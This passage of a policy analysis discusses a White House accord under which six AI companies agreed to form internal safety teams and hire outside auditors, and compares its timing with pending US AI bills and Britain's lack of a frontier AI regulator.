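The White House commitments are weaker but faster. Six companies signed the Accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). On 3 December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors. Still, the auditors could be at work well before most of the SAFE AI Act's duties began.

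None of the bills had become law by 4 December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Even if one passed, Britain would still have no frontier AI regulator, though British users would probably benefit from any changes the American companies made to their models.
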